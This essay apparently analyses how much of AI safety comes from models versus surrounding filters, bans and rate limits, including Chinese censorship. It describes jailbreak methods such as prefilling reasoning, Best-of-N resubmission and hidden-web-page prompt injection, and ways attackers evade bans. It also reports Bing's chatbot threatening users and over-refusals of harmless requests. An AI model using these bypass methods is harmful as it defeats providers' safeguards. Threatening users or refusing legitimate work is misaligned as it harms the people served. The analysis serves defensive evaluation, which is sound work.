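*UniSAFE* compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 on 6,802 risky scenarios that ask for text or images, and separates refusals by the model from refusals by the surrounding system. GPT-5 refused considerably more often than Gemini on every kind of task. For text, the model itself wrote most of GPT-5's refusals, whereas most of Gemini's were errors or empty responses from the surrounding system.

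For images, every refusal from either service was an error or an empty response. The researchers suspect that both companies run additional filters on image generation. The image services may also have no way to decline in words, in which case a refusal by the model would look like a block by a filter. Both services gave harmful results more often for images than for text. GPT-5 did so in 26% to 35% of the image tasks and 6% to 13% of the text tasks, and Gemini in 44% to 54% of the image tasks and 27% to 36% of the text tasks.

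So a single safety figure for "GPT-5" can combine refusals that would probably remain without OpenAI's filters with others that might not. Comparing Gemini's text and image results doesn't isolate the effect of filters either, because Google uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images.

Researchers with inside knowledge can say more definitely which layer produced a refusal. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve leading models questions that force a choice between two values, such as giving a customer what they ask for and being honest. Claude Opus 4 refused biology questions outright much more often than questions on other topics. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, attribute this to constitutional classifiers, separate filters that the company had put around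 Opus 4.

A reader who saw only the refusal rates could easily have attributed them to Opus's character, which the paper set out to study. Zhang and colleagues found the actual cause by looking at questions on which Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed. Many of the refusals they found were false alarms, including one to a user who wanted a study plan for synthetic biology.

The two sibling models also differ in size and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust. Several larger models refused and smaller ones answered. The researchers suspect the refusals came from too much safety training. The test also gives little idea of how much harm the classifiers prevent, because it included few truly dangerous biology questions. The AI systems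 that generated the questions often refused to write dangerous ones.

### Hours and dollars

All these counts depend on which attacks the researchers sent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, instead measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using an already public method. The second system took more than seven hours and a new method, or about 40 times as much effort. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

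AISI credits the progress to several things, including new kinds of safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations live, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks, but it doesn't say how much each contributed to the 40-fold improvement. The comparison also covers only two systems. The same team tested both and had probably improved by the second test, so the second system's advantage is, if anything, larger than it looks.

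In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. The model was the same in both cases, so its general good judgement can't explain the difference. Anthropic and others had built some of their classifiers specifically for biology, but they could also have trained the model more heavily on that subject. Finding out which mattered more would require testing the model with the classifiers off.

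According to the summary published with the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That ratio reflects the loss of both the filters and the refusal training. But AISI notes that some poorly defended closed services were compromised about as quickly as open-weight models.

More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with results from a public competition in which people attacked the models. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies concludes that robustness improved mainly because companies invested in defences. That seems right, but we can't tell from this figure whether the money was better spent on the model or on the software around it.

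Newer measurements show the same wide spread between companies. FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker would have had to spend in its July 2026 test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each one FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. Gleave stressed that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since a determined attacker would adjust the prompt after each refusal.

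By November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 50 tries against Astra or 12 against Neon.

Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defence that takes an expert a working day to break may take a computer very little effort, or the other way round. Whether researchers count hours, dollars or attempts, they are measuring how hard the whole service is to break, which doesn't show how hard it would be with one layer missing.

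### Results with each layer on and off

To learn what a filter contributes, a tester has to run the same attacks with and without it. The easiest way is to let the filter record its verdict on every prompt but pass all of them on to the model, so that the tester also sees how the model would have handled the ones the filter wanted to block. Each attack then falls into one of four groups. In this invented example, two systems each face 100 attacks:

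| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and model would both stop it | 40 | 70 |
| Only the filter would | 30 | 0 |
| Only the model would | 20 | 20 |
| Neither would | 10 | 10 |
| Filter's share of refusals | 78% | 78% |
| Harmful answers without the filter | 40 | 10 |

Suppose Systems A and B each face 100 attacks. In each system, the filter blocks 70, the model refuses 20 of the remaining 30, and ten succeed. The refusals are the same in both systems, so they can't show how much each system depends on its filter. Without the filters, the number of successful attacks would rise from ten to 40 in System A but stay at ten in System B.

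Each added layer doubles the number of on-off combinations, from eight with three layers to 64 with six. A tester can work out the results for most of these from one set of recorded verdicts, as long as the filters only allow or block text. A defence that rewrites the prompt, such as SemanticSmooth, needs separate runs because it changes what the model receives. A useful shortcut is to remove only the strongest safeguard and test the rest, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their seven.

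The tester should also send harmless requests through every combination and let the attackers adapt to each combination. Otherwise a filter could score well because it blocks ordinary users too, or because the attackers had prepared only for the model.

Outsiders can't do most of this for a closed service. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tried to test defences on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the vendor's own filter already kept the success rate of its text attacks near zero, which left almost nothing for another defence to improve. The paper cites Hackett and Garraghan (2026), who could tell filter blocks from model refusals very accurately from outside, using status codes, response times and wording. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also looks separately at refusals by the provider's interface and by the model. Separating the two gives outsiders the filter's share, which is 78% for both systems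 in the table, but doesn't show what the model would have done with the blocked prompts.

The companies could measure how much safety each layer supplies. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a nearly ideal pair for this because they differ mainly in their output controls. Sending the same attacks to both would give a good idea of how many of Fable's refusals depend on its classifiers. OpenAI has done part of this work by testing GPT-6 Astra and its misuse monitor separately. Results for the same prompts under both conditions, including harmless requests, are still missing. A company could publish only the four counts for each topic, which would give customers a good deal of information without revealing to attackers which prompts got through.

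## Whether Chinese censorship sits in the model or in the service

Several Chinese developers publish a model's weights and also offer the model on their own website, so anyone with enough computing power can put the same question to both versions. This brings outsiders closer to seeing how the network behaves alone than they can get with Claude or GPT, whose filters they can't switch off. Political questions suit this comparison because American models answer many that Chinese models won't, so ordinary safety training is unlikely to explain the refusals.

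### What Chinese rules require

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which China's internet regulator and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists them as enacted. They govern services offered to the public in mainland China, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to that public. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

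The details are in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The standard grew out of a technical document for providers assessing the safety of their services. The contents list of an earlier version, also translated by CSET, includes a keyword library, a bank of questions for testing what the model generates and another for testing what it refuses. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website on AI compliance, reports that the current version specifies at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions, covering 31 kinds of risk. The site also notes that the standard is officially a recommendation, unlike the measures.

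In CSET's translation, the 2024 draft defined a provider as anyone offering a service to the public through an interactive or programmable interface. This definition covers both a chat website and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It wouldn't cover someone in Toronto who downloads the weights for her own use.

The standard has requirements for the model and for the safety measures around it, so a company has reason to work on both. A keyword list suits a filter, which engineers can update within minutes of a new scandal. Refusal tests also give the company a reason to train the model. The rules alone are therefore not enough to tell where a particular company has put its censorship.

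### Ten thousand questions that DeepSeek-R1 censored

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They began with an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts were harmful requests that happened to be set in China, so a refusal from R1 would not show whether it was protecting the Communist Party or declining to help with a crime.

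The researchers therefore built a set of questions without that overlap. They took their topics from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and sorted them into 96 categories. GPT-4o wrote some of the questions, and the researchers found the rest in Twitter and Reddit posts. They removed every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B flagged as harmful, then put the rest to R1 and kept the ones it censored, about 10,030 in total.

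This set contains only questions that R1 censored, so its 100% censorship rate doesn't measure how often R1 censors these topics. To measure that, the researchers generated 30 new questions in each category. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% in 86 of them. The Great Leap Forward had the lowest rate, at 67%.

R1 skipped its usual reasoning in all of the censored answers. In 97% of them it gave a stock statement favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. In the other 3% it said it couldn't answer. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

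This behaviour persisted when people ran R1 on their own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares the internal workings of different models, and identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Alibaba's Qwen3.

The restriction was part of the weights, but it was easy to get around. When Naseh and colleagues began R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, R1 answered 98% of the questions it had censored. In similar tests by FAR.AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped with dangerous requests when the opening of its reply was written for it. The American company Perplexity removed R1's censorship more permanently by training it further on 40,000 prompts. Its version, R1-1776, censored none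 of the 10,030 questions, but it may have lost some accuracy. Two AI judges compared 600 pairs of answers and more often preferred the facts given by the original R1 when its reasoning had been started for it.

Censorship also did not pass to the smaller models based on R1. DeepSeek had trained six existing models on about 800,000 examples to give them R1's reasoning ability, a process called distillation. None of the six censored more than 0.3% of the questions. Distillation can transfer censorship if the examples contain it. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. A company that builds on a Chinese model could therefore inherit a lot of censorship or almost none, depending on a few dozen training examples it may never have looked at.

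### QwQ-32B on a private computer and on its official site

By contrast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally, and most of those 13 were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. It was much stricter on its official website, and Naseh and colleagues found that web chatbots blocked many prompts that the corresponding local models answered.

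This is the closest in the literature to a direct test of one model with and without its surrounding protections, but it is incomplete. The researchers give no censorship rate for the website, so we can't calculate how much the service added. They had also selected the questions for R1, and QwQ may censor others that R1 answers. The 13 are also clear refusals, while R1 mostly censored by giving stock answers.

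Even so, testing only the official websites or only the weights is not enough. Both models censor on their websites, so someone who tested only those might wrongly expect both to censor after a download. Testing only the weights would lead to the wrong conclusion that QwQ's users in China can discuss almost anything.

R1 is good evidence for the view that safety belongs in the model, because a restriction that DeepSeek trained into the network remained when the model ran on other computers. But it remained only where the new owner didn't change it. QwQ fits the view that safety belongs to the deployed system, since the same network was permissive in one deployment and strict in another. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes R1 itself as a mixture of the two. In DeepSeek's official app, server filters can interrupt or overwrite an answer that the model has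 already begun to produce. Lin concludes that R1's censorship is neither a detachable mask nor a fixed part of the model.

### R1's reasoning and its final answers

In early 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara audited R1 for content that appeared in its reasoning but was censored from its answer (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). They assembled 646 topics from the same archive of deleted Chinese articles and asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each one.

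For twelve topics, the API returned no reasoning and no answer. It sent the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of these and a blank response for the other eight. On another 72 topics, R1's reasoning mentioned the subject but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

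Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's general model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation that appeared in V3's replies. But V3 is also censored, so the comparison would miss anything that both models leave out. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, V3 censored about 13% of the questions that R1 censored.

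The error messages came from DeepSeek's service, because a neural network doesn't return API errors. The source of the 72 evasive answers is less clear. R1 itself may have changed the subject, or software on the server may have replaced its answer, and the researchers note that DeepSeek hasn't made clear whether anything intervenes at that stage. Running the same 646 prompts on downloaded weights would probably have shown which it was.

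Blocked and evasive answers together account for 13% of the topics, far below the rates Naseh and colleagues found. The two audits don't really conflict, because they define censorship differently. An answer that recited the official position on Taiwan would count as censored for Naseh and colleagues, but not for Qiu and colleagues if it contained the word "Taiwan".

### Newer models and blocked spreadsheets

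The clearest evidence about the service comes from outside censorship research. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on routine questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 of the questions as "high risk" when Spörer used Moonshot's own API. It answered all 20 when he sent the identical requests through NanoGPT, an intermediary that passed them to Moonshot's servers.

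Eight of the refused questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Six were about Nintendo, and Spörer could find nothing political in its report. Three DeepSeek models, including R1, also failed on five questions about Kweichow Moutai, with the same "Content Exists Risk" error that Qiu and colleagues had seen.

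The weights and the service seem to react to different things. R1 showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate the deleted articles. Its training had evidently restricted how it answered direct questions about politics, but not how it processed political text. DeepSeek's service, by contrast, blocked a question about revenue because of a name elsewhere in the prompt.

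Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, encountered a similar filter while testing models on a guessing game that used the opening paragraphs of 1,024 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Moonshot rejected nearly every prompt that contained all of them. Potash repeatedly halved the set and traced the problem to three paragraphs, about a class of Taiwanese frigate, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist. Moonshot's filter was inconsistent, and occasionally let through a prompt that it otherwise blocked. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, rejected at least the paragraph about the activist, but that paragraph also mentions prostitution, so the trigger may not have been political.

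*SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark of information seeking, reports that a filter on Alibaba's cloud blocked every attempt to use the Wikipedia articles on the former Chinese leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. Nearly 98% of all blocks on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B involved articles about Chinese history.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to estimate how much one company's filter contributes to censorship. The researchers asked models to write social media posts promoting 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 factual claims critical of China, each with four different wordings.

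| Model | Wrote the post: uncontroversial facts | Wrote the post: facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi K3 could answer. Even if Kimi had written all 55 of those posts, it would have complied with about 52% of the prompts instead of 24%, still far below its 88% rate on other political facts. So the filter can't explain the whole drop, and Kimi's training probably explains much of the rest.

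Quelle and colleagues reached every model through OpenRouter, another intermediary, and Moonshot's filter still worked, although requests to Kimi K2.6 through NanoGPT had somehow avoided it. Testing through an intermediary is therefore a poor substitute for running the weights, because the tester doesn't know which protections are still in place. GLM's small drop needs similar caution, since Potash and Spörer both found a filter on Z.ai's own service.

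Censorship inside the weights is also shifting from refusals to steered answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that the downloadable Qwen3-8B censored 74% of a set of adversarial prompts, while several Qwen models on Alibaba's API returned too many errors to test. In the later Qwen3.5, outright refusals fell to zero, but the model steered its answers towards the official line more than any earlier version. The evidence covers only four generations of models from one company, but if the trend continues, counting refusals will no longer detect this censorship.

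The date of a test matters too. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) show in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that DeepSeek responded differently in February and April 2025 when asked to repeat Wikipedia's text on Taiwan. A fair comparison of weights and service would use the same prompts in the same week.

### Whether political filters stop other abuse

A filter that catches the name of a purged official might also catch a request for bomb-making instructions. The Chinese standard covers more than politics, so a company that follows it should have some protection against other kinds of harm. But there is very little evidence that these filters stop jailbreaks, and most of what exists suggests they don't work well.

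Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether Chinese censorship sits in the model or in the service. They took requests for help with authoritarian political projects that models had refused, and let a program try up to 64 disguised versions of each. The program got the Chinese models to answer about 75% of the requests they had first refused in English. Across all ten models in the study, how often a model refused was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals held up against the disguised requests. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they count blocks by the provider as refusals, so the figures don't distinguish the model's own refusals from the provider's filtering.

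Those requests were political. The best evidence on weapons and cyberattacks is FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, where disguised requests almost always succeeded. DeepSeek's service had blocked Spörer's questions about Kweichow Moutai's revenue, though he was using earlier models and the filter may have changed between the two tests. Still, it seems that a company can run a political filter sensitive enough to block questions about revenue while having almost nothing that stops a determined attacker from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks.

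Censorship in the service is technically plausible because a filter can catch much of the political content it targets by looking for names and events. A user who asks about Tiananmen usually has to mention it, whereas a jailbreak can hide its subject.

None of these experiments can show whether censorship discourages people from attempting abuse, as Peter Bright suggested it had for XiaoIce. No one has published a comparison of how a Chinese model's weights and its official service respond to the same harmful requests, both plain and disguised. CAISI's 2026 tests of Chinese models covered only the weights.

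### Censorship counted as safety

Many people would object to treating political censorship as a safety measure, because a model that won't discuss Tiananmen protects a government from its citizens and harms historians, journalists and anyone else who wants to know what happened.

The official vocabulary makes it easy to confuse safety with censorship. The Chinese word *ānquán*, which appears throughout the standard, means both "safety" and "security". CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* points out that a draft companion standard on labelling training data defines the term to include people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. Under such a definition, a company could improve its score by suppressing accurate history.

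Liu and colleagues show that models can refuse requests for reasons far removed from preventing harm. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they concerned China and 24% when they concerned a foreign country. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, then declined to help with the same petition in China. The models even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government. American models showed a weaker version of the pattern, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign country.

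The objection is right about scoring. A benchmark of protection against harm should leave these refusals out, or count them as false alarms like any other block on a legitimate request. Otherwise censorship can be mistaken for caution. In the main test by Quelle and colleagues, Kimi K3 promoted 25% of the state propaganda claims, compared with 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their test of China-critical facts suggests that Kimi's lower rate was partly due to avoiding the subject.

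The score excludes censorship, but censorship is still evidence about where restrictions sit. DeepSeek trained R1 to recite the official position on Taiwan, and could have trained it to refuse weapons requests in the same way. Moonshot's filter would be missing from a downloaded copy of Kimi whether it screened for frigates or nerve agents.

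## Whether rate limits and account bans hold off attackers

Rate limits and account bans restrict the person sending messages, while filters and refusal training respond to what the messages contain. Limits and bans matter most when an attacker keeps trying, because someone with a jailbreak that works once in a hundred attempts can keep sending it until it works.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

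1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer from a model, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. The model would score 99% on a benchmark that sent each harmful prompt once, but an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed within a day.

A rate limit doesn't change the chance that each attempt succeeds, only how quickly an attacker can make attempts. If the cap is 20 messages a day, 100 attempts take five days from one account or half a day from ten. The cap therefore achieves little by itself if new accounts are free.

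### How many accounts a success costs

Bans make the attacker use up accounts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, closes the account with probability q, or does neither. If it does neither, the attacker is back where he started and tries again. The chance that success comes before a ban is therefore

p/(p + q).

For p = 1% and q = 10%, that is 9%, so the attacker needs about 11 accounts per success. The table shows other values of q, with p still at 1%.

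| Chance of a ban per attempt | Success comes before a ban | Accounts per success | Messages per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 50% | 2 | 50 |
| 10% | 9% | 11 | 9 |
| 50% | 2% | 51 | 2 |

In every row, the attacker sends about 100 messages. Bans only spread those messages over more accounts, so their value depends on how hard accounts are to get. At q = 10%, a success takes 11 accounts, which cost $5.50 if throwaway accounts are 50 cents each. If each account requires a different person's passport, most attackers couldn't get 11. On a private copy of the model, q is zero and attempts are unlimited.

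Outsiders have some estimates of p but hardly any of q. They can't calculate q from Anthropic's published ban totals because nobody knows how many attacks there were. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan estimates p at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If q were 10% for both, an attacker would need about eight accounts per success on Astra and three on Neon.

The formula also assumes that a ban comes immediately, but providers often review accounts after the replies have gone out. If the review happens once a day and the daily cap is 50 messages, an attacker with p = 1% has about a 40% chance of succeeding before the review. With a cap of ten messages, the chance is about 10%. A rate limit is more useful when the provider reviews accounts, because it limits how many messages an attacker can send before the review.

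### Attempts that aren't independent

An attacker's attempts may not be independent, so repeated attempts can succeed less or more often than the success rate for a single attempt suggests. A 1% success rate might mean that every prompt works one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a failed prompt is pointless, and the attacker has to write new ones. But attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first.

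Providers learn too, and one that notices a jailbreak can block it for everyone, which reduces p for people who have never used it. It may also notice that several accounts share a payment card and close them all at once. The 11 accounts then give the attacker much less than 11 separate chances.

The International AI Safety Report found that attackers given ten attempts succeed about half the time, but this figure doesn't show how much more attempts would help. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time, and an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But the figure would also be 50% if attacks always worked on half of the targets and never on the other half, and then more attempts wouldn't help. The figure comes from developers' own reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the Safety Report notes that the success rate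 had been falling.

These were also prompt injection attacks, which account bans do little to stop. The account belongs to the victim, so closing it would punish the wrong person. The attacker is limited by how many people's models read his hidden instructions, and he can put the same text on a thousand web pages. Rate limits and bans mainly defend against a provider's own users.

### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

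Microsoft's limits on Bing Chat in February 2023 addressed a different failure of independence, in which the model became less reliable as a conversation went on. Soon after the launch, the chatbot threatened several users. In a two-hour conversation, it told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him. Microsoft said that long sessions could "confuse" the model.

About ten days after launching the Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited each session to five turns. It also programmed Bing to end the chat if a user asked about its feelings. Users could still open a new session, so the turn limit was a much weaker restriction than a cap on total messages.

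A hypothetical example shows why limiting session length could still work. Suppose the chance of a threatening reply is 0.1% on each of the first five turns and 2% on every later turn. A 30-turn conversation then has about a 40% chance of producing at least one threatening reply. If the user sends the same number of messages in six sessions of five turns, the chance is about 3%.

Many users said the limit made the product useless, and Microsoft gradually raised it to 30 turns. Some people could still bring Sydney back with special prompts, and hidden text on one website had the same effect when Bing read the page. The limit therefore probably helped less with deliberate attacks than with ordinary conversations that drifted. It's hard to know how much it helped even with those conversations, because Microsoft changed the chatbot's instructions around the same time.

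### Patterns across many requests

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that an account's history reveals more than a single request applies especially to attackers who keep retrying. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that automated attacks on filters need many flagged requests. Such an attacker may eventually get past the filter, but monitoring across requests can detect the failed attempts.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting the same request with small changes until some version gets through. A filter that checks each message separately may block 299 versions and let the 300th through, but a system that keeps a record of the first 20 can stop the account long before then. Anthropic also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns, which its classifiers can detect only by examining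 many requests together.

In the early 2025 talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025) said that preventing jailbreaks forever would probably be too hard, and that it was more tractable to make persistent malicious access harder, for instance by responding quickly once somebody finds a jailbreak. Bans work well for this because a long project gives the provider many chances to catch the attacker. Suppose an attacker has a working jailbreak, and each message he sends with it carries a 1% risk of a ban. He will almost certainly get one answer, but he has only a 13% chance of sending 200 messages before he loses the account. Bans are therefore a bigger obstacle for a criminal who needs a model's help for weeks than for someone who wants a single dangerous recipe.

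The accounts OpenAI banned in October 2026 were used for the longer kind of work. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the US and Iran under their names. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare pitches to editors. Real journalists ask for the same help, so the requests would have contained little to trigger a filter or a refusal.

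The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create documents that they passed off as leaks. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how they also used it to write progress reports, apparently for their superiors. OpenAI could compare the claims in those reports with what had appeared in the media. An account's history can therefore provide evidence about a whole campaign, including parts that didn't involve AI.

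But the bans came late. Nearly 100 articles had appeared or reappeared under the seven Iranian names between July 2025 and October 2026, and some of the Russian claims had spread widely enough to draw official denials. Antoniuk also reports that local employees, who seemed not to know who they were working for, had produced much of the Russian centre's research themselves. OpenAI found that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", so the operators could probably carry on without ChatGPT, though less efficiently.

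### New accounts and other companies' models

The Russian and Iranian operators had both already evaded one restriction by using VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. The Russian operators used them because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia.

Others have spread their work over many accounts. OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who managed several accounts through proxy servers. In the ScopeCreep campaign, attackers signed up with temporary email addresses and used the accounts for one-off sessions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. Spreading work this way defeats any check that relies on a single account's history. The provider has to connect the accounts, for example by noticing that they are all being used to work on the same program.

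A banned group can also return. OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation in October 2024 and was banning its accounts again a year later, according to *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). The operators also made videos with other companies' AI tools, so even a permanent ban by OpenAI wouldn't have stopped them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a group may use different models at different stages of its work. The weakest provider's q then matters more than the strictest one's, at least for tasks that both companies' models can do.

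Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) explains that the company began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed on information of its own. But this means some of OpenAI's bans depend on another company's moderators. If WhatsApp stopped looking for scammers, OpenAI might catch fewer of them.

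Attackers can also steal an account instead of opening one. Anthropic reports misuse with credentials stolen from a business customer. The stolen account may have a long, harmless history and a high rate limit, and closing it cuts off a paying customer. The main clue is a change in how the account is used, which the provider can detect only if it has a record of normal use.

It is hard to judge bans overall from these examples, because they all come from campaigns that somebody caught. The reports leave out people who gave up after their first ban and people whom nobody noticed. Bans probably deter casual attackers much more than organised ones. A state-backed group can treat losing a few accounts as routine, while a teenager who loses the account he uses for homework may not try again.

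### Customers whose messages the provider doesn't keep

Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it removes the records the provider would use to find patterns across interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. An attacker who got hold of such an account could try a jailbreak repeatedly without those systems connecting the attempts.

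Anthropic closed this gap for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 by requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Its employees can't read the conversations by default, and reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept.

Both companies then looked for a compromise. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which automated software looks for patterns across a customer's messages. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. The messages stay on the customer's computers or in encrypted storage, and only the customer has the keys to that storage. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a problem, but not what anyone wrote, and can use this to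 decide whether to act against the account.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. When the automated system flags something, the alert goes directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well against attackers who steal credentials, because a customer such as a bank has a strong reason to stop them. It looks weaker if the customer is the attacker, or if one of the employees who receive the alerts is dishonest.

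Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use even Fable 5.2, released in November, without data retention for their internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that the live classifiers still apply to these customers and that the company may withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. This partly restores, for now, the exemption that Anthropic ended in June, so protection for these customers again relies more on judging each request on its own.

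### Identity checks and legitimate researchers

A provider can make bans more effective by checking who its users are, since passports are harder to fake than email addresses. Checking everyone would be unpopular and expensive, though, and OpenAI uses identity checks mainly to decide who gets more help with computer security. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote there that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user.

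The programme exists partly because ordinary safeguards obstruct honest work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for working code to demonstrate a published flaw in web software. Defenders write such code to check that a repair has worked. With the default safeguards, the system flagged the request or the model declined it, but a verified defender got the code. When the user asked to try the code on a live website, GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users who face stronger checks, complied.

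OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable. The three levels of access therefore differ mostly in which requests the system refuses.

This makes a verified account valuable to thieves, because it comes with fewer refusals than any account they could open themselves. Individual members must show a government identity document, and since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members without one go back to standard access. The passkey requirement means a stolen password is not enough to get in, but verified members could still misuse their own accounts.

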